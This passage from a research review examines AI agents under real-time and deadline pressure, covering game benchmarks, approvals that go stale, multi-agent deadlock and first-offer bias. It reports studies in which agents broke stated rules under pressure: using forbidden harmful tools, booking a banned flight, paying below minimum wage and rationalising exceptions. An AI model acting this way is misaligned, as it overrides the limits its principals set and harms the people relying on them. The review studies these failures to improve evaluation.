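Wen and colleagues' preferred agent, AgileThinker, combines slow and fast thinking during the game. It runs a planner alongside a faster model that reads the planner's unfinished reasoning and chooses the next move. Its average score fell from 0.90 at the slowest setting to 0.58 at the fastest, a much smaller drop than when the planner ran alone. But this arrangement may only work with capable models. When Schneider and colleagues built the same kind of agent from a small model, it lost 60% of its reward on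 familiar tasks under high time pressure.

### Does thinking longer help?

Many models let developers choose how much they reason before answering. With the clock paused, all six models that Tang and colleagues compared scored higher at high reasoning effort than at low. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58%, and Claude Opus 5 from 62% to 70%.

Tang and colleagues describe the effect of higher effort as mixed when thinking takes time. On the token clock, higher effort reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. On the wall clock, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 16% to 8% in the first run, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's rose from 6% to 8%.

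That last improvement disappears when all three runs are included. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live averages 13.3% at low effort and 10.7% at high effort. All six models had a lower three-run average at high effort in real time. For three of them the difference was only four attempts out of 150, which could easily be chance. But a developer who chose the setting in a paused test would have picked high effort every time, and that would not have helped any of the six in real time.

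Cutting off a model's reasoning when time runs out also works poorly. When Wen and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, it averaged about 0.01 in the medium-difficulty games. The reactive agent, which used a model that doesn't reason at length before answering, averaged 0.39. R1 had usually not chosen a move when it was interrupted, so it did nothing.

The right amount of thinking can also change within a single task. Tang and colleagues give the example of Tetris, where a player has time to compare several positions while a piece is high above the stack but much less when it is about to land. A fixed reasoning setting can't adapt to this. The model has to recognise how much time it has left, and a paused test doesn't reward it for doing so.

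### Failing by doing nothing

One reason for the poor live scores may be that models never learned to act quickly. Schneider and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small model. They trained one copy on versions of Snake and Frogger that paused while it reasoned.

The researchers then let the games run at speeds from 400 tokens per step down to 50, or about two sentences. At the fastest speed, the model lost at least 97% of its reward on every task. In a Frogger task that required crossing the road and coming back, which the model had not trained on, it won 49.2% of games at 400 tokens per step, 8.0% at 200, 0.3% at 100 and none at 50.

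Schneider and colleagues sorted the losses into logic errors and real-time errors. A logic error is a bad move, such as stepping in front of a car that the agent could see coming. A real-time error happens when the agent doesn't move in time, such as when a car hits the frog while the agent is still thinking. All of this model's losses were real-time errors, which a paused game would not have shown. At 50 tokens per step, the model hardly got to act, so the absence of logic errors is weak evidence that it reasoned well. But at 400 tokens, it won about half its games and still made no logic errors, so its reasoning seems to have been sound.

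Training in a running world recovered much of the lost performance. The results for Snake at 50 tokens per step, as a share of the maximum reward, were as follows:

| Training | Familiar tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| In games that wait | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| In games that keep running | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Also receiving new observations while reasoning | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Also starting slowly and speeding up during training | 0.85 | 0.60 |

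Much of the original collapse therefore came from how the model had learned to play, rather than from a fixed limit on what it could do in 50 tokens. The gradual increase in speed also suggests that slower worlds are a useful place to start training. However, the last two steps helped much less on the new task, and these results come from one small model in two simple games.

Learning to answer quickly can also cause new mistakes. Schneider and colleagues trained another copy that had to produce a move within every step. It never lost the Frogger round trip through inaction, but at 50 tokens per step it lost 75.8% of games through logic errors. The copy trained with all three changes won 69.3% of games at that speed, losing 19.0% through inaction and 11.7% through bad moves.

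More capable models also fail in both ways. Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label the main cause of 2,326 failed wall-clock attempts by twelve models. It attributed 19% to thinking for too long, 13% to acting or waiting at the wrong moment and 9% to missing a change in the environment. It attributed most of the rest to causes such as clicking in the wrong place, misunderstanding the task or running out of time with no more specific cause. GPT-6 Astra was one of the twelve models, although it wasn't given the list of models it was judging.

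A pause removes the penalty for thinking too long, but the other two timing failures can still occur if events happen between actions. In one web task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop customers from booking cancelled cruises. It closed two departures correctly, but an update reopened one of them 100 seconds into the task. The model received a screenshot of the change six seconds later but overlooked it, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise open for booking. A paused test could catch this kind of failure if its designers included the update.

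Fast models made different mistakes from slow ones. They answered quickly enough to act at the right time, but often misjudged when to act. Among the three models with a fixed level of reasoning, including Jev, only 0.7% of failures came from thinking too long, while 26.1% came from acting when they should have waited or waiting when they should have acted, about twice the share for the other models.

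### How far do these results apply?

GPT-6.1-sol's 19-second delay is disastrous in Snake but would hardly matter for an agent with an hour to answer an email. Pan and colleagues' 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to office work.

Gaia2, the simulated smartphone benchmark, is closer to everyday use. One task is to ask colleagues who should order a cab, and order one if nobody replies within three minutes. The checker allows some leeway around the deadline, so a few seconds of thinking may not matter. But Froger and colleagues report that GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, which had the best overall score (42%), failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Agents did better on these tasks when thinking took no simulated time, so the delay explains at least part of the problem, though the tasks might also be harder for other reasons.

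A pause helps much less when an agent lacks the basic skill. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and Karthik R. (2025) had models play popular 1990s games using only what appeared on the screen. The best models completed 0.48% of the live version and 1.6% of a version that paused for them. Pausing more than tripled the score, but the models still rarely got past the opening of a game. Pan and colleagues count this as only a partial comparison, and the models date from early 2025, so the exact ratio is weak evidence about current agents.

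The more recent comparisons also have limits. Pan and colleagues gave models text descriptions, which leave out the delays and errors of reading a screen. Tang and colleagues used screenshots, but only one per second. They also used only 50 tasks, so each task accounts for two percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort scored 16%, 14% and 24% in three wall-clock runs, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance. The drop from 35 completed tasks to 7 is far too large to be explained by this variation between runs.

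Newer models may also lose less when the world keeps moving. GPT-6 Astra at high effort took about 4.0 seconds per decision on the wall clock, slightly longer than Claude Opus 5 at low effort, but it succeeded in 42.7% of attempts, compared with 15.3% for Opus 5. Its lead could come from using limited time better or from being better at the tasks. Separating these explanations would require a run on the paused clock, which Tang and colleagues didn't do for GPT-6 Astra.

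All of these experiments measure skill by food eaten, lines cleared or tasks completed. Even where a task includes a rule, the score doesn't separate breaking that rule from other failures. In Tang and colleagues' auction, which has a $3,600 limit, an agent that bids $3,700 and one that bids too late both count as failures, although only the first went over the limit.

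## Does a running clock change whether agents keep to their rules?

A running clock probably does change whether agents keep to their rules, but hardly anyone has tested this directly. In a simulated city, AI agents had about twelve times as many collisions when the simulation kept running as when it paused for them. Most of those collisions happened while the agents were still deciding what to do, so they are better evidence of slowness than of willingness to break rules. Other studies find that agents break rules more often after messages about urgent deadlines, but the simulations in those studies still pause while the agent decides. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether agents that follow a rule in a paused simulation choose to break it in a running one.

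### How could speed lead to a broken rule?

An agent that runs out of time may fail at its task, as many did in the live games. It could also break a rule in at least three ways, each of which would leave different traces in the test record. The ticket-buying agent, which must not spend more than $100 without asking, again serves as an example.

The agent may have to act before it has finished thinking about the rule. If the site gives it only a moment to accept a $140 seat, it may pay before it has considered its spending limit. Violations would then become more common as thinking time shrinks, even if the price stays the same, and the agent's reasoning would often end without mentioning the limit. Evaluators could check this in a paused test by capping the agent's tokens. If the same violations appear, limited thinking time could explain them without any change in the environment.

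The agent may also act on outdated information. It sees a seat for $95, decides to buy it, and pays $140 because the price rose in the meantime. Its reasoning would look sound and mention the limit. Violations would increase with the action age, and longer reasoning would tend to make them more common.

Or the agent may skip a check because checking takes time. It could reload the page or ask the user before paying, but somebody else might take the seat first. Evaluators would see fewer price checks and fewer questions to the user as the clock speeds up, even when the agent had time for them. If the agent resumed checking once evaluators made the checks instantaneous, it had probably skipped them because of the time they took.

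Skipping a check comes closest to what people usually mean by misalignment, because the agent gives up a safeguard for a better chance of finishing the task. An agent that is trying to follow the rule can still break it because its information is stale or its reasoning is unfinished.

### What do agents do when a message tells them to hurry?

The largest body of evidence concerns deadlines that exist only in words. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents two simulated tools for the same task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions named the harmful tool, described the damage it would do and warned the agent not to use it. The safe tool always returned an error, with an explanation that the system behind the tool was at fault, not the agent. Only the harmful tool could finish the task, so an agent that kept to the rules had to keep failing or give up.

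The 979 scenarios covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and AI systems that copy themselves or extend their own influence. Each scenario had six versions, one for each kind of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. The pressures included time pressure, financial losses, and the threat of replacing the agent.

The pressure came in twelve messages of increasing intensity, sent by increasingly senior people. Under time pressure, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour away. The messages also raised the stakes from an operational loss of under 5% to one of over 95%, and described progress checks that increased from monthly to once a second. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used the harmful tool. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

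| Model | No pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 20.1% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% |
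| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% |
| **Average** | **18.6%** | **46.4%** |

Every model used the harmful tool more often under time pressure, but the results without pressure poorly predicted the size of the increase. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the tool at almost the same rate (3.6% and 3.7%), but under time pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash used it five times as often.

When the researchers asked directly, the models answered in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, so they had not misunderstood the rule.

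The deadline's share of the increase is harder to determine. A run without pressure gave the agent up to 12 turns, while a full run gave it up to 156, with the safe tool failing every time. Some agents may have used the harmful tool because they had more chances to, or because nothing else had worked. The averages for the six kinds of pressure also ranged only from 42.8% to 49.0%, with time pressure in the middle, so the models seem to have responded more to pressure in general than to deadlines in particular.

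There was also no real clock, and nobody was checking on the agent every second. The next message arrived only when the agent gave up or used all twelve turns, so an agent with "less than an hour" left could have thought for a week without missing anything.

A described deadline can therefore provide useful evidence about whether an agent will skip checks when it believes time is short. It can't make the agent's information stale or interrupt its reasoning. It may also exaggerate the effect of a real clock, since executives keep reminding the agent of the deadline, whereas an agent on a live website may not notice that it is running late. An agent might also notice that nothing enforces the deadline and take this as a sign that it is in a test.

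### What if no permitted action works?

Some deadlines can't be met without breaking a rule. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using air travel. It searched the trains and found the fastest would arrive five hours late. After several more attempts, it decided the urgency justified an exception and booked a flight. When the researchers removed the urgent wording but kept the same trains, the agent apologised and said no permitted route was available.

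A broader test combined three adapted agent benchmarks with a medical scenario. In the high-pressure version, the user's goal conflicted with a rule, and in some tasks no plan could satisfy both. An automated verifier checked at each step which applicable rules the agent had kept. The last column scores, from 0 to 5, how strongly the agent argued in its written reasoning for overriding a rule it had acknowledged.

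| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Change in points | Rationalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | −10.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | −13.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | −3.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | −22.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | −16.6 | 4.6 |

GPT-4o reached its goal more often under high pressure (69.0%, up from 60.9%) while keeping fewer rules, which suggests that breaking them sometimes helped it succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both measures.

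Jiang and Tang also kept the urgent messages and tool failures away from the part of the agent that made the plans. This reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 22.4 points to 12.5, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6. The conflict between goal and rule may have been enough to cause the drop that remained in GPT-4o.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) supports this explanation with newer models and a better control. Ling, Han and Wang had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, make economic decisions over 30 periods with memory of their past actions. The performance target rose every ten periods. A matched control was identical except that the target stayed at its first level.

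In the investment scenario, agents had to meet a return target without putting too much money into one asset. None of them broke that limit in the first ten periods. Once the target was too high to reach within the limit, the models broke the limit in 87.5% of their decisions on average, and in 84.0% over the last ten periods. The control group never broke it. GPT-5.4's violation rate went from 0% to 100% in a single step, although it had one of the lowest rates on one-off decisions (10.7%).

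In another scenario, agents set wages. The final cost target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never paid less than the minimum. The other five models did, and Qwen3-Max did so in each of the last ten periods.

This study had no live clock either, since the simulation moved forward one period at a time. But a live clock could create the same conflict without anyone raising a target. If the cheap seats sell out while the ticket-buying agent is thinking, only the $140 seat is left, and the agent has to overspend or fail. In a paused test, the cheap seats would still be available, so the agent would never face that choice. A slow agent might therefore break more rules under a live clock, because the permitted options could run out before it acts. None of these studies tested that possibility.

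How an agent is pressured also affects whether it keeps to its rules. In the one-off investment decisions, all eight models refused when a user asked them outright to exceed the limit. When given only a return target, two of them exceeded the limit in more than 90% of cases. Telling an agent to hurry may likewise have a different effect from putting it in a situation where hurrying is an advantage, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

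### The same streets, paused and running

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) may be the only matched comparison of agent safety on paused and running clocks. Eight models that can read images, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, had to deliver a package in a simulated city. At each step, the model received pictures of the street and chose to move up to four metres, turn, or wait for up to three seconds. The streets contained pedestrians, vehicles, oil patches and traffic signals.

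Each model attempted the same 36 routes in a paused version and a running version. In the paused version, everyone else froze while the model decided and moved again once it acted, while in the running version they kept moving as it decided.

| | Paused | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
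| Collisions while deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions while acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |

The running clock made no apparent difference to whether the package arrived, but it did change the agents' safety ranking. The model Inkling had the fewest collisions in the paused city, while Claude Fable had the fewest in the running one. Grok went from relatively few collisions to the most.

About 84% of the collisions in the running city happened while the agent was deciding. Each move covers a fixed distance, so the agent was presumably standing still while people walked into it. The simulator can also count one long contact several times, so 40 collisions may represent fewer than 40 separate accidents.

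Collisions while acting, which are more relevant to the agents' choices, nearly doubled, as one would expect if agents were moving into gaps that had closed while they were thinking. This doesn't prove that explanation, because the instructions also differed. In the running version, agents were told that the world would keep moving and that longer moves carried more risk.

The agents did become more cautious. The share of four-metre moves fell from 32.7% to 15.2%, and shorter moves became more common. But shorter moves require more decisions, and in this city the agents spent more seconds standing in people's way with every decision. Taking shorter moves could therefore have increased total collisions, even though it made each move safer.

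Traffic rules are the closest this benchmark comes to a test of rule-keeping. An agent breaks them if it enters the road away from a crossing or steps onto a crossing without a walk signal. These violations count against a safe delivery, but so do collisions and hazards such as oil. The drop from 19.8% to 0.7% therefore doesn't establish that agents broke traffic rules more often when the world kept moving.

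### Does more reasoning help agents keep to the rules?

Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline in rule-keeping, because capable models use it to construct justifications. Their results support this only moderately. The two models with the highest rationalisation scores had the largest drops in rule-keeping, but Llama-3-70B had the third-highest score and the smallest drop. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also started from a much higher level, and even under high pressure they kept more of the rules than the other three models. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, also awarded the rationalisation scores.

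A better test is to make the same model reflect more. When Jiang and Tang asked agents to look for violations in their plans before acting, GPT-4o's drop grew from 16.6 points to 18.0, while Qwen3-32B's shrank from 13.0 to 12.2. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so they could easily be due to chance.

Some evidence points the other way. In the study by Sehwag and colleagues, o3, which reasons at length before answering, used the harmful tool in 12.6% of the time-pressure scenarios, against 44.4% for GPT-4o, which does not. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering, and it had the highest rate of all twelve models. The models differ in many other ways, including their safety training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

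The city experiment comes closer, because Xu and colleagues changed the reasoning effort of the same eight models on the same routes. When effort was raised above the default, collisions while the agents were acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions while they were deciding rose from 34.3 to 56.1. The extra thinking may have led to slightly better moves, but the agents took so much longer to decide that they were less safe overall. Claude Fable, for example, took 51.9 seconds per decision at higher effort, up from 5.8 at medium effort, and gained only 19 centimetres of progress per decision.

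Longer reasoning may help an agent keep to its rules when a permitted solution exists, because the agent is more likely to find it or remember a rule it would otherwise overlook. If no permitted solution exists, the agent should refuse, and longer reasoning may hurt by giving it more chances to talk itself into an exception. A running clock adds a separate problem, because a carefully chosen action may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Testing this explanation would require varying the reasoning effort, the speed of the simulated world and whether a permitted solution exists, and none of these studies varied all three.

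### A bad choice or a late one?

In a real-time test, an agent may break a rule because it chose badly or because the situation changed before its action took effect. Evaluators can distinguish the two by checking each action against both the state the agent saw and the state in which the action took effect.

| | Permitted when it took effect | Forbidden when it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted in the state the agent saw** | No violation | A late choice |
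| **Forbidden in the state the agent saw** | A bad choice that happened to break no rule | A bad choice |

In the lower left cell, an agent may set off against a red signal but reach the road just after the signal changes. A test that scores only outcomes would count this as good behaviour, although the agent was willing to break the rule.

The traffic rules in the simulated city provide an example of a late choice. Suppose the following happens at a crossing:

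1. The agent receives a picture that shows a walk signal. Crossing is permitted.
2. The agent thinks for 5.83 seconds, which is how long one of the decisions recorded by Xu and colleagues took.
3. Four seconds into that time, the signal changes.
4. The agent steps onto the crossing. Because it entered without a walk signal, the simulator records a violation and places a car between 3 and 9 metres away. The car moves at 4.5 metres per second, so it can reach the agent within two seconds.

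If the agent had stepped out two seconds earlier, it would have entered legally and could have finished crossing after the signal changed. Its choice was correct given what it saw. Whether this is an alignment failure depends on what the agent could have known about its own delay.

If an agent had no reason to expect a running clock, it broke the rule because it was too slow. Schneider and colleagues note that developers generally train agents in environments that pause while the agent decides, so an agent may never have needed to learn how slow it is.

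In the running version of the city, however, the instructions say that the world keeps moving while the agent thinks, and each new prompt gives the elapsed time. The agent has enough information to estimate the risk. Suppose the walk signal lasts 20 seconds and the agent sees it at a random moment. The probability that it changes before the agent moves is

$$\frac{5.83}{20} \approx 29\% .$$

An agent that crosses whenever it sees a walk signal would therefore enter illegally about 29% of the time. It could instead wait until it sees the signal change to "walk" and then cross. If it waits one second at a time and thinks for 5.83 seconds before each action, it will first see the new signal at most 6.83 seconds after the change. It then needs another 5.83 seconds to decide to cross, so it will enter less than 13 seconds into the signal, with at least seven seconds to spare. An agent that knows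 all this and still takes the 29% risk is being reckless. It seems fair to count that as an alignment failure, even though each choice was permitted in the state the agent saw.

A single late violation is weak evidence of recklessness, but the agent's later actions can help explain it. After each action in this benchmark, the agent receives a message listing any collision or violation. If it then starts waiting for a fresh signal, it was probably slow to understand its situation. If it keeps stepping out late, either it can't learn from the messages or it gives the rule too little weight. Asking it to explain how long its decisions take, and what that means for crossing safely, would help distinguish these last two explanations.

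Some events don't fit the table. If a pedestrian walks into an agent that is still thinking, the agent has taken no new action, so evaluators have to judge the earlier choice that left it standing there. An agent may also misread the picture and make a choice that would be reasonable only if its reading were correct. When a choice was bad, evaluators still have to read the agent's reasoning and look at which checks it made to find out whether it ran out of time to consider the rule or decided to ignore it.

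In a paused test, nothing changes between the agent's observation and the start of its action, so the agent can't break a rule by acting on outdated information. At the crossing, the signal would still have shown "walk" when the agent stepped out, and the test would have recorded no violation. The violations that remain are easier to attribute to the agent's decisions.

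## Which failures arise only when events overlap in time?

An approval can be out of date by the time the action runs, and a test that freezes the world during review hides this problem. Agents that act at the same moment can also block one another, which a test may not show if the agents take turns. But acting in real time can also help. In some experiments, people cooperated far more when they could react to each other immediately.

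### How an approval goes out of date

Programmers call the gap between checking something and relying on the check "time of check to time of use". *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, in which a program with special privileges checks a file and then opens it by name. If an attacker swaps the file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked.

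A person who approves an agent's actions adds another check, and with it another gap. Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices and needs consent for every payment. The following sequence expands an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026):

1. At 10:00, the agent confirms that invoice 4711 is correct and that the supplier is in good standing. It asks for permission to pay.
2. At 10:20, a reviewer reads the request and approves it.
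3. At 10:22, the fraud team blocks the supplier.
4. At 10:25, the payment system reaches invoice 4711 in its queue, finds the approval and pays.

The agent and the reviewer both judged correctly, but the money still went to a blocked supplier because the system checked only whether someone had approved the payment. If the fraud team had acted at 10:10, the reviewer could have made the same mistake by relying on the agent's summary from 10:00.

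The same thing can happen with a file. A reviewer approves an agent's code change, the agent edits the code again, and the software merges the newer version under the old approval. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved. Before agents, the person who approved a change on GitHub, a code-sharing site, typically also held the login session that authorised the merge, which tied the approval to the action. If the approval is stored separately from the process that merges the code, the merge can go ahead without it.

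An action can even run before the approval arrives. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that early versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Anthropic has since fixed this flaw.

### Slower review, older facts

In a live world, every minute of review is another minute in which the facts can change. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$, the agent thinks for a time $a$, and the reviewer takes a time $r$. The probability that something relevant has changed by the time the action runs is

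$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda (a + r)} .$$

If something relevant changes once an hour on average and the agent thinks for 10 seconds, the chance of a change before the agent acts is about 0.3% without review. A ten-minute review raises it to about 16%. If the request waits 16 hours overnight, a change is almost certain.

Review may prevent more harm than its delay causes, since reviewers catch bad requests. But if a test freezes the world while the agent thinks and the reviewer decides, approvals can't go out of date, so the test leaves out this risk of slow review.

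Designers can include this failure in a turn-based test by scheduling a change between the approval and the payment. In the invoice example, the fraud team would get a turn after the reviewer. The failure disappears only if the test allows nothing else to happen between the two steps.

### How often do agents act on old information?

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of this problem in agents built on language models. They took simulated tasks from banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls. They labelled 56 of these as possibly vulnerable because one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged.

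They then tried three countermeasures on an agent running GPT-4o: rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences, monitoring the agent's tool calls for those sequences, and fusing the two calls into a single operation. Together, these reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The average gap between the two calls fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

The 12% probably counts only the vulnerable plans that the automatic monitor caught, though Lilienthal and Hong don't say so. Hand labelling found a possible vulnerability in 55 of the agent's 66 plans, which is far more than 12%. The monitor caught only 14% of those 55, or about eight, and eight out of 66 is 12%. If so, the drop to 8% is a difference of about three tasks. By the hand count, rewriting the requests reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.

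The labels also mark opportunities for failure, not actual harm. The shorter gap is the more solid result, but a fused tool reads a record and acts on it without going back to the model, so neither the model nor a reviewer can check what the record showed before the tool acts. A reviewer would have to approve a condition in advance, such as "pay if the supplier is still active".

Jiang and colleagues tested what agents do when the information does change. They ran ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one case, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked, then changed to $700 before the agent clicked.

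All ten agents bought the ticket. Seven of them failed all 14 cases, and the other three failed nine. Those three selected buttons through the page's code instead of by their position on the screen, so a pop-up that appeared over a button didn't intercept the click. This method didn't help when prices changed, items sold out or login codes expired before the agent entered them.

None of the agents reliably looked at the page again before acting. These results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the test pages were purpose-built and meant to change while agents were planning. Buying at $700 is a late choice in the sense of the previous section, and a page that froze at $500 would have hidden it.

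### Does checking again solve the problem?

Jiang and colleagues also tested two remedies on one of the ten agents. Warning it in its instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The other remedy was a program that monitored the page during planning and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. The agent failed all 14 cases without this program, but with it failed none in ten runs of each.

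About 0.13 seconds still passed between the last check and the click, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. The researchers couldn't eliminate this gap because browsers offer no general way to freeze a page while an outside program decides what to do. An agent in a paused test therefore benefits from a frozen page, which it won't have on the real web.

The program can also cancel an action after a harmless change, such as a new advertisement loading. On a busy page, this could cause frequent interruptions.

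Human approvals raise the same difficulty over longer periods. *Beyond Approved Actions* proposes approvals that work only once and lapse if the target, the value or the surrounding state changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) likewise requires the authorisation to be valid when the action takes effect. It reports that LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building agents, run approved calls without rereading the approval or rechecking the outside state.

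But strict rechecking can stop an agent from getting anything done. If every change cancels the approval and the reviewer has to start again, the expected number of reviews for each completed action is

$$\frac{1}{e^{-\lambda r}} = e^{\lambda r} .$$

If a price changes every 30 seconds on average and each review takes two minutes, approving an exact price would take an average of $e^4$, or about 55, reviews. That is nearly two hours of a reviewer's time. Approving a range, such as any price up to $100, avoids most of this work because only a change that crosses the limit requires another review. In a test with a frozen price, both kinds of approval would need one review, so evaluators would have no reason to prefer the range.

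Replacing the human reviewer with a faster one shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines systems in which a language model judges each action before it runs, while the controlled equipment keeps changing. Its central question is how long an approval stays valid. According to the paper, no known earlier work estimates this.

### What happens when several agents act at once?

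Overlapping decisions can cause trouble even when every agent has up-to-date information. The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra formalised in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can get a second one, and they remain in deadlock until somebody puts a fork down.

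In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), language models played the philosophers. In the simultaneous version, all five agents saw the same state before choosing an action. In the sequential version, they acted in turn, and each saw what the previous agent had done. The table shows how often the groups deadlocked when the agents couldn't exchange messages.

| Model | Sequential | Simultaneous |
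|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 90% |
| Random choices | 0% | 13% |

Someone who ran only the sequential version would conclude that Gemini 2.5 Flash never deadlocks. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally badly in both versions. In the sequential version, it often chose to wait, and its games reached the limit of 30 time steps without enough progress.

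Each percentage comes from only 20 or 30 games, so GPT-5.2's 25% isn't clearly different from the random player's 13%. The sequential groups also ate less per time step (0.12 meals for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.45 in the simultaneous version), which suggests each agent got fewer moves and so fewer chances to get stuck. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the benefit of taking turns.

Random choices did better than every model, likely because copies of the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If one copy starts with the left fork, the others probably will too, whereas random players rarely all do the same thing at once.

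Small changes to the setup removed most of the deadlocks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the deadlock rate fell from 90% to 0% when the instructions had odd- and even-numbered agents start with different forks. Three rounds of messages before each move also brought it to 0%, but a single round left it at 87%. With ten philosophers instead of five, the rate was 10%. Messages can also help agents coordinate for harmful purposes, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

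The simultaneous version doesn't use a live clock, because everyone waits until all five agents have chosen. In real time, the agents would reach for forks at slightly different moments, and a slower agent might see that a fork was gone and change its plan, which could prevent some deadlocks. Telling the Gemini agents to wait a turn or two at random before grabbing a fork also reduced the deadlock rate to 0%. But if all five looked at the table and then thought for ten seconds, small differences in speed wouldn't help, since each would be acting on a view from before anyone had moved. Hasan and BusiReddyGari didn't test either real-time case.

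These deadlocks are failures of coordination, and no agent broke a rule. An agent stuck in real work might override another agent's lock on a file or an account. This benchmark offered no forbidden way out, so it provides no evidence about whether agents would take one.

### The advantage of answering first

When agents compete, the order in which messages arrive can decide who wins. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. The customers' agents could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

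The customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The smallest gap they report is 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1, which chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when it hired contractors. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time in some conditions.

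A business's position in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, whichever came first in the list. The advantage therefore seems to depend on when an offer arrives. If the test had held every offer until all three were ready, the agents might have compared them properly.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) provides some support for this. It gave 28 models 3,600 hotel choices and showed all the options for each choice together. Five small models picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, but the other 23 responded to the hotels' features. This is only a rough comparison because the models and tasks differ from those in the Microsoft study.

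It is less clear how much taking the first offer harms customers. If the competing offers were equally good, the agent lost nothing. Bansal and colleagues argue that agents would miss better offers that arrived late. That seems likely for an agent that pays before they arrive, but the selection rates alone don't measure the loss.

The advantage of answering first could also discourage oversight. A business that has a person approve each offer will usually answer later than one that lets its agent reply alone. In a market like this one, the slower business would lose most of its sales for reasons unrelated to price or quality, and might drop the approval step to compete. A test that pauses the market during approval would remove this pressure. The Microsoft study didn't include human approval, so this is a prediction.

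### Can real time improve conduct?

Fast reactions can also make cooperation easier, at least between people. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play 60-second matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They used four sets of payoffs and, with each set, varied how often players could react to each other.

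When players could switch at any moment and see each other's choices, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When the researchers divided the minute into eight turns, the rate was less than half as high. When players made a single choice without seeing the other player's, cooperation almost disappeared.

The likely explanation is that a quick response leaves a defector little time to profit. In the hardest version, mutual cooperation paid 10 points, mutual defection paid 8, and a lone defector received 18 while the other player got nothing. Suppose your partner defects for the rest of the match as soon as they can respond to your defection. If their response takes $\tau$ seconds and $T$ seconds remain, defecting pays only when

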